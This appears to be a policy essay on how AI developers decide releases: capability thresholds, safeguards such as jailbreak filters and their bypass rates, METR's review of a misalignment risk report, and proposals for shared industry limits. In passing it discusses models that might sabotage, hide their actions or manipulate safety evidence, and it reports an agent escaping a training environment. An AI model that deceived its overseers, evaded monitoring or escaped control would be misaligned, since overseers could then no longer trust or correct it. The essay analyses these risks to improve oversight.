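Anthropic's latest models show why release decisions need more than a capability label. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are again one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

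A label based on underlying ability would be the same for both products. It wouldn't show who can reach the dangerous abilities, how hard the safeguards are to get past, or how carefully Anthropic checks applicants. Those facts determine which product adds more risk, and the answer isn't obvious.

Suppose Fable has 10 million users, of whom 1 in 100,000 wants help with a serious attack, and its safeguards fail against 2% of those people:

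10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02 = 2

Suppose Mythos has 5,000 vetted users, and 1 in 1,000 is an attacker who got through the checks. With few safeguards in the way, all of them get help:

5,000 × 0.001 = 5

Mythos is then the riskier product. If Fable's safeguards failed against 10% of attackers instead, 10 people would get help from Fable, and Fable would be the riskier product. The ranking can therefore reverse without any change in the model's abilities. These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would also have to consider how skilled each group of attackers was.

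The shared label is right for theft, though, because a thief would get the same weights either way, without Anthropic's filters or checks. So it makes sense to set the security of the weights mainly by capability, as Google does, and to set the conditions of release by context.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also separates how capable a system may become from who may have it. It proposes three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its intended use and safety record. If these four factors point to different tiers, the highest applies. A frontier model offered for schools would still be in the frontier tier, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". This rule would prevent the kind of exemption that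 xAI gave its coding model.

The drawback is that good safeguards can't lower the tier either. Toh and Jain would open the frontier tier only to vetted organisations, so Anthropic apparently couldn't offer Fable 5.2 to the general public however well its filters worked. They also propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers, which would work just as well with a more flexible rule about safeguards.

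### When the safety argument depends on a lack of ability

A company can pass the later assessment mainly because its models have limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the strength of the safeguards or alignment training.

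METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that readers of the public version can't see, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. So although the conclusion was reassuring for July, the assessment behind it is much less reassuring about later models.

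The problem is easier to see if the risk is split into three parts: the chance that a model is able to do catastrophic harm, the chance that such a model would try, and the chance that nobody would stop it. Suppose these are 1%, 5% and 50%:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025

That is 1 in 4,000. Now suppose that the next model is 90% likely to have the ability, while nothing else changes:

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225

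The risk is now about 1 in 44, or 90 times higher. To get back to 1 in 4,000, the company would have to make the product of the other two chances 90 times smaller. A more capable model may also be better at hiding what it does, so the chance of stopping it could fall just when it needs to rise. These figures are also made up, but they show how safeguards that seemed sufficient can become badly inadequate without anyone weakening them.

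Anthropic has planned for this change, at least on paper. Its recommendations to the industry allow the case against sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, a developer would probably need some combination of four things:

- internal barriers and code review that leave a model few chances to do damage
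- tests showing that the model can't commit sabotage without anyone noticing
- monitoring or restriction of what models do inside the company
- evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage

METR's review suggests that this replacement case was not ready in July. Two of the four items also depend on tests that a model could distort. Anthropic expects the difficulty to grow once AI can automate research, because models may then do much of the analysis behind the risk assessment. It recommends that analysts seriously consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

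A developer has to begin this work before its models become dangerous. If it accepts a risk mainly because its models have limited capabilities, it needs to know how close they are to exceeding those limits and have its other arguments for accepting the risk ready before they do. Otherwise the capability threshold gives an early warning, but the developer can't act on it in time except by stopping.

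### Attempts to measure the safeguards

Companies have spent years developing tests of capability, but measuring how well safeguards work is newer. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* called frontier safeguards "nascent" and documented the known limits of each approach.

One difficulty is that people disagree about how serious a failure is, as the US government and Anthropic did over the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June. They had no common scale for severity. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards.

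On 10 November, the Forum proposed an industry scale for rating jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy. The scale is based on CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws, which helps security teams decide what to fix first. A jailbreak that takes an expert hours to get one mildly harmful answer would presumably rate far below one that anybody could copy and use across a whole field.

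That would make arguments about known failures more orderly. It can't show how many failures remain undiscovered, and it matters who assigns the score. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, has found that companies listen to its findings but often make the final decision themselves. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies dispute how severe a problem is, decide alone when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

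Outsiders can also compare safeguards directly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions, which measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the testers broke those of two rivals for under $300 each. All four developers could say their models had safeguards, so a common measure that distinguishes between them is useful.

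Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both figures sound small, but repeated attempts matter here as they do in cyberattacks. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.986²⁰ = 25%

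for the OpenAI model, and 69% for Google's. If the company closed the account after the third attempt, the chances would be only about 4% and 16%. A score for the safeguard alone is therefore incomplete in the same way as a score for capability. Residual risk also depends on how quickly the company notices an attacker and whether that person can open another account.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

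OpenAI wants all the leading developers to agree on when they must stop and show that their safeguards are sufficient. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The principles, quoted in Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and that progress past each capability threshold should require a demonstration that "sufficient safeguards are in place".

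The requirement to demonstrate safeguards extends the companies' existing sequence to the whole industry. The evolving limit adds a ceiling that can rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next, then

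Perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. At a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity is attractive because it is precise and developers can track it during training. But it depends on which text the model predicts. The scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) were measured on the company's own code, so a shared standard would need other text that every developer could use and none had trained on. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model can make a weapon, which tools it has or who is using it. It looks like a better version of the compute threshold, useful for deciding when to start an assessment but not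 for deciding its outcome.

OpenAI seems to accept this, since it wants to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. That depends on both the model and the available methods of oversight. AISI's December report that models are becoming harder to monitor suggests that such a threshold may be close.

Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thinks the post amounts to saying that "there are no limits". He is right about the text, because a limit without a level doesn't forbid anything. The proposal could still become a real constraint if governments filled in what is missing. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and incident reports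 in September, and the company has some reason to want rules that bind its rivals. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

### Who makes the hard judgement

There is a strong practical case for starting with capability and deciding by context, because it combines the early warning of a capability test with facts about who will use the model. The Forum adds that with this approach, companies avoid paying for elaborate safeguards too early but still have a fixed point at which they must begin.

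But this approach only moves the most difficult question to the judgment about context. Testers can check whether a model can exploit a software flaw, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on safeguards that are hard to measure, an unknown number of attackers, and a tolerance for risk that each company sets for itself. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. All of these people work for the company or sit on its board, and they have the weakest evidence when a delay would cost the most.

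A company can also change how much protection a threshold requires. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stronger security standard had to stop. It first applied the standard to a model that same month. Anthropic plausibly explained that, for weapons, the main worry was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by an employee. But the capability threshold stayed the same, so someone who read only the thresholds would not have seen that the required protection had narrowed.

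The usual reply is that companies tried fixed rules and found them unworkable, and Anthropic's record supports this. Its first policy required tests every three months, but the company found that staff were rushing to meet the schedule instead of improving the tests. The policy also specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, and required a sixfold safety buffer before the next threshold. Anthropic dropped both rules because such methods could soon be out of date and nobody could confidently say how large the buffer should be. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance.

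These are good reasons not to write testing methods into a policy years ahead, but weaker reasons to leave the final judgement to the company. A rule can let developers choose their methods while specifying who reviews the safety argument, what evidence the reviewer sees, and what happens if the argument isn't good enough. Aviation regulators let engineers decide how to build a wing, but they don't let a manufacturer approve its own justification for missing the safety target. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately determine which safety arguments are adequate.

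Some fixed requirements for safeguards also look workable already. FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard entirely from defences that at least one developer runs in production, so a company would struggle to argue that they are impossible. The standard would need regular revision and might not be enough for a much more capable model. But it would at least stop a developer from calling its safeguards sufficient when they are clearly worse than its competitors'.

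The collective action problem is a better objection to strict rules, but it supports binding all developers, as OpenAI also proposes. In the meantime, even if an outside review by METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, the policy would still leave the decision to Anthropic.
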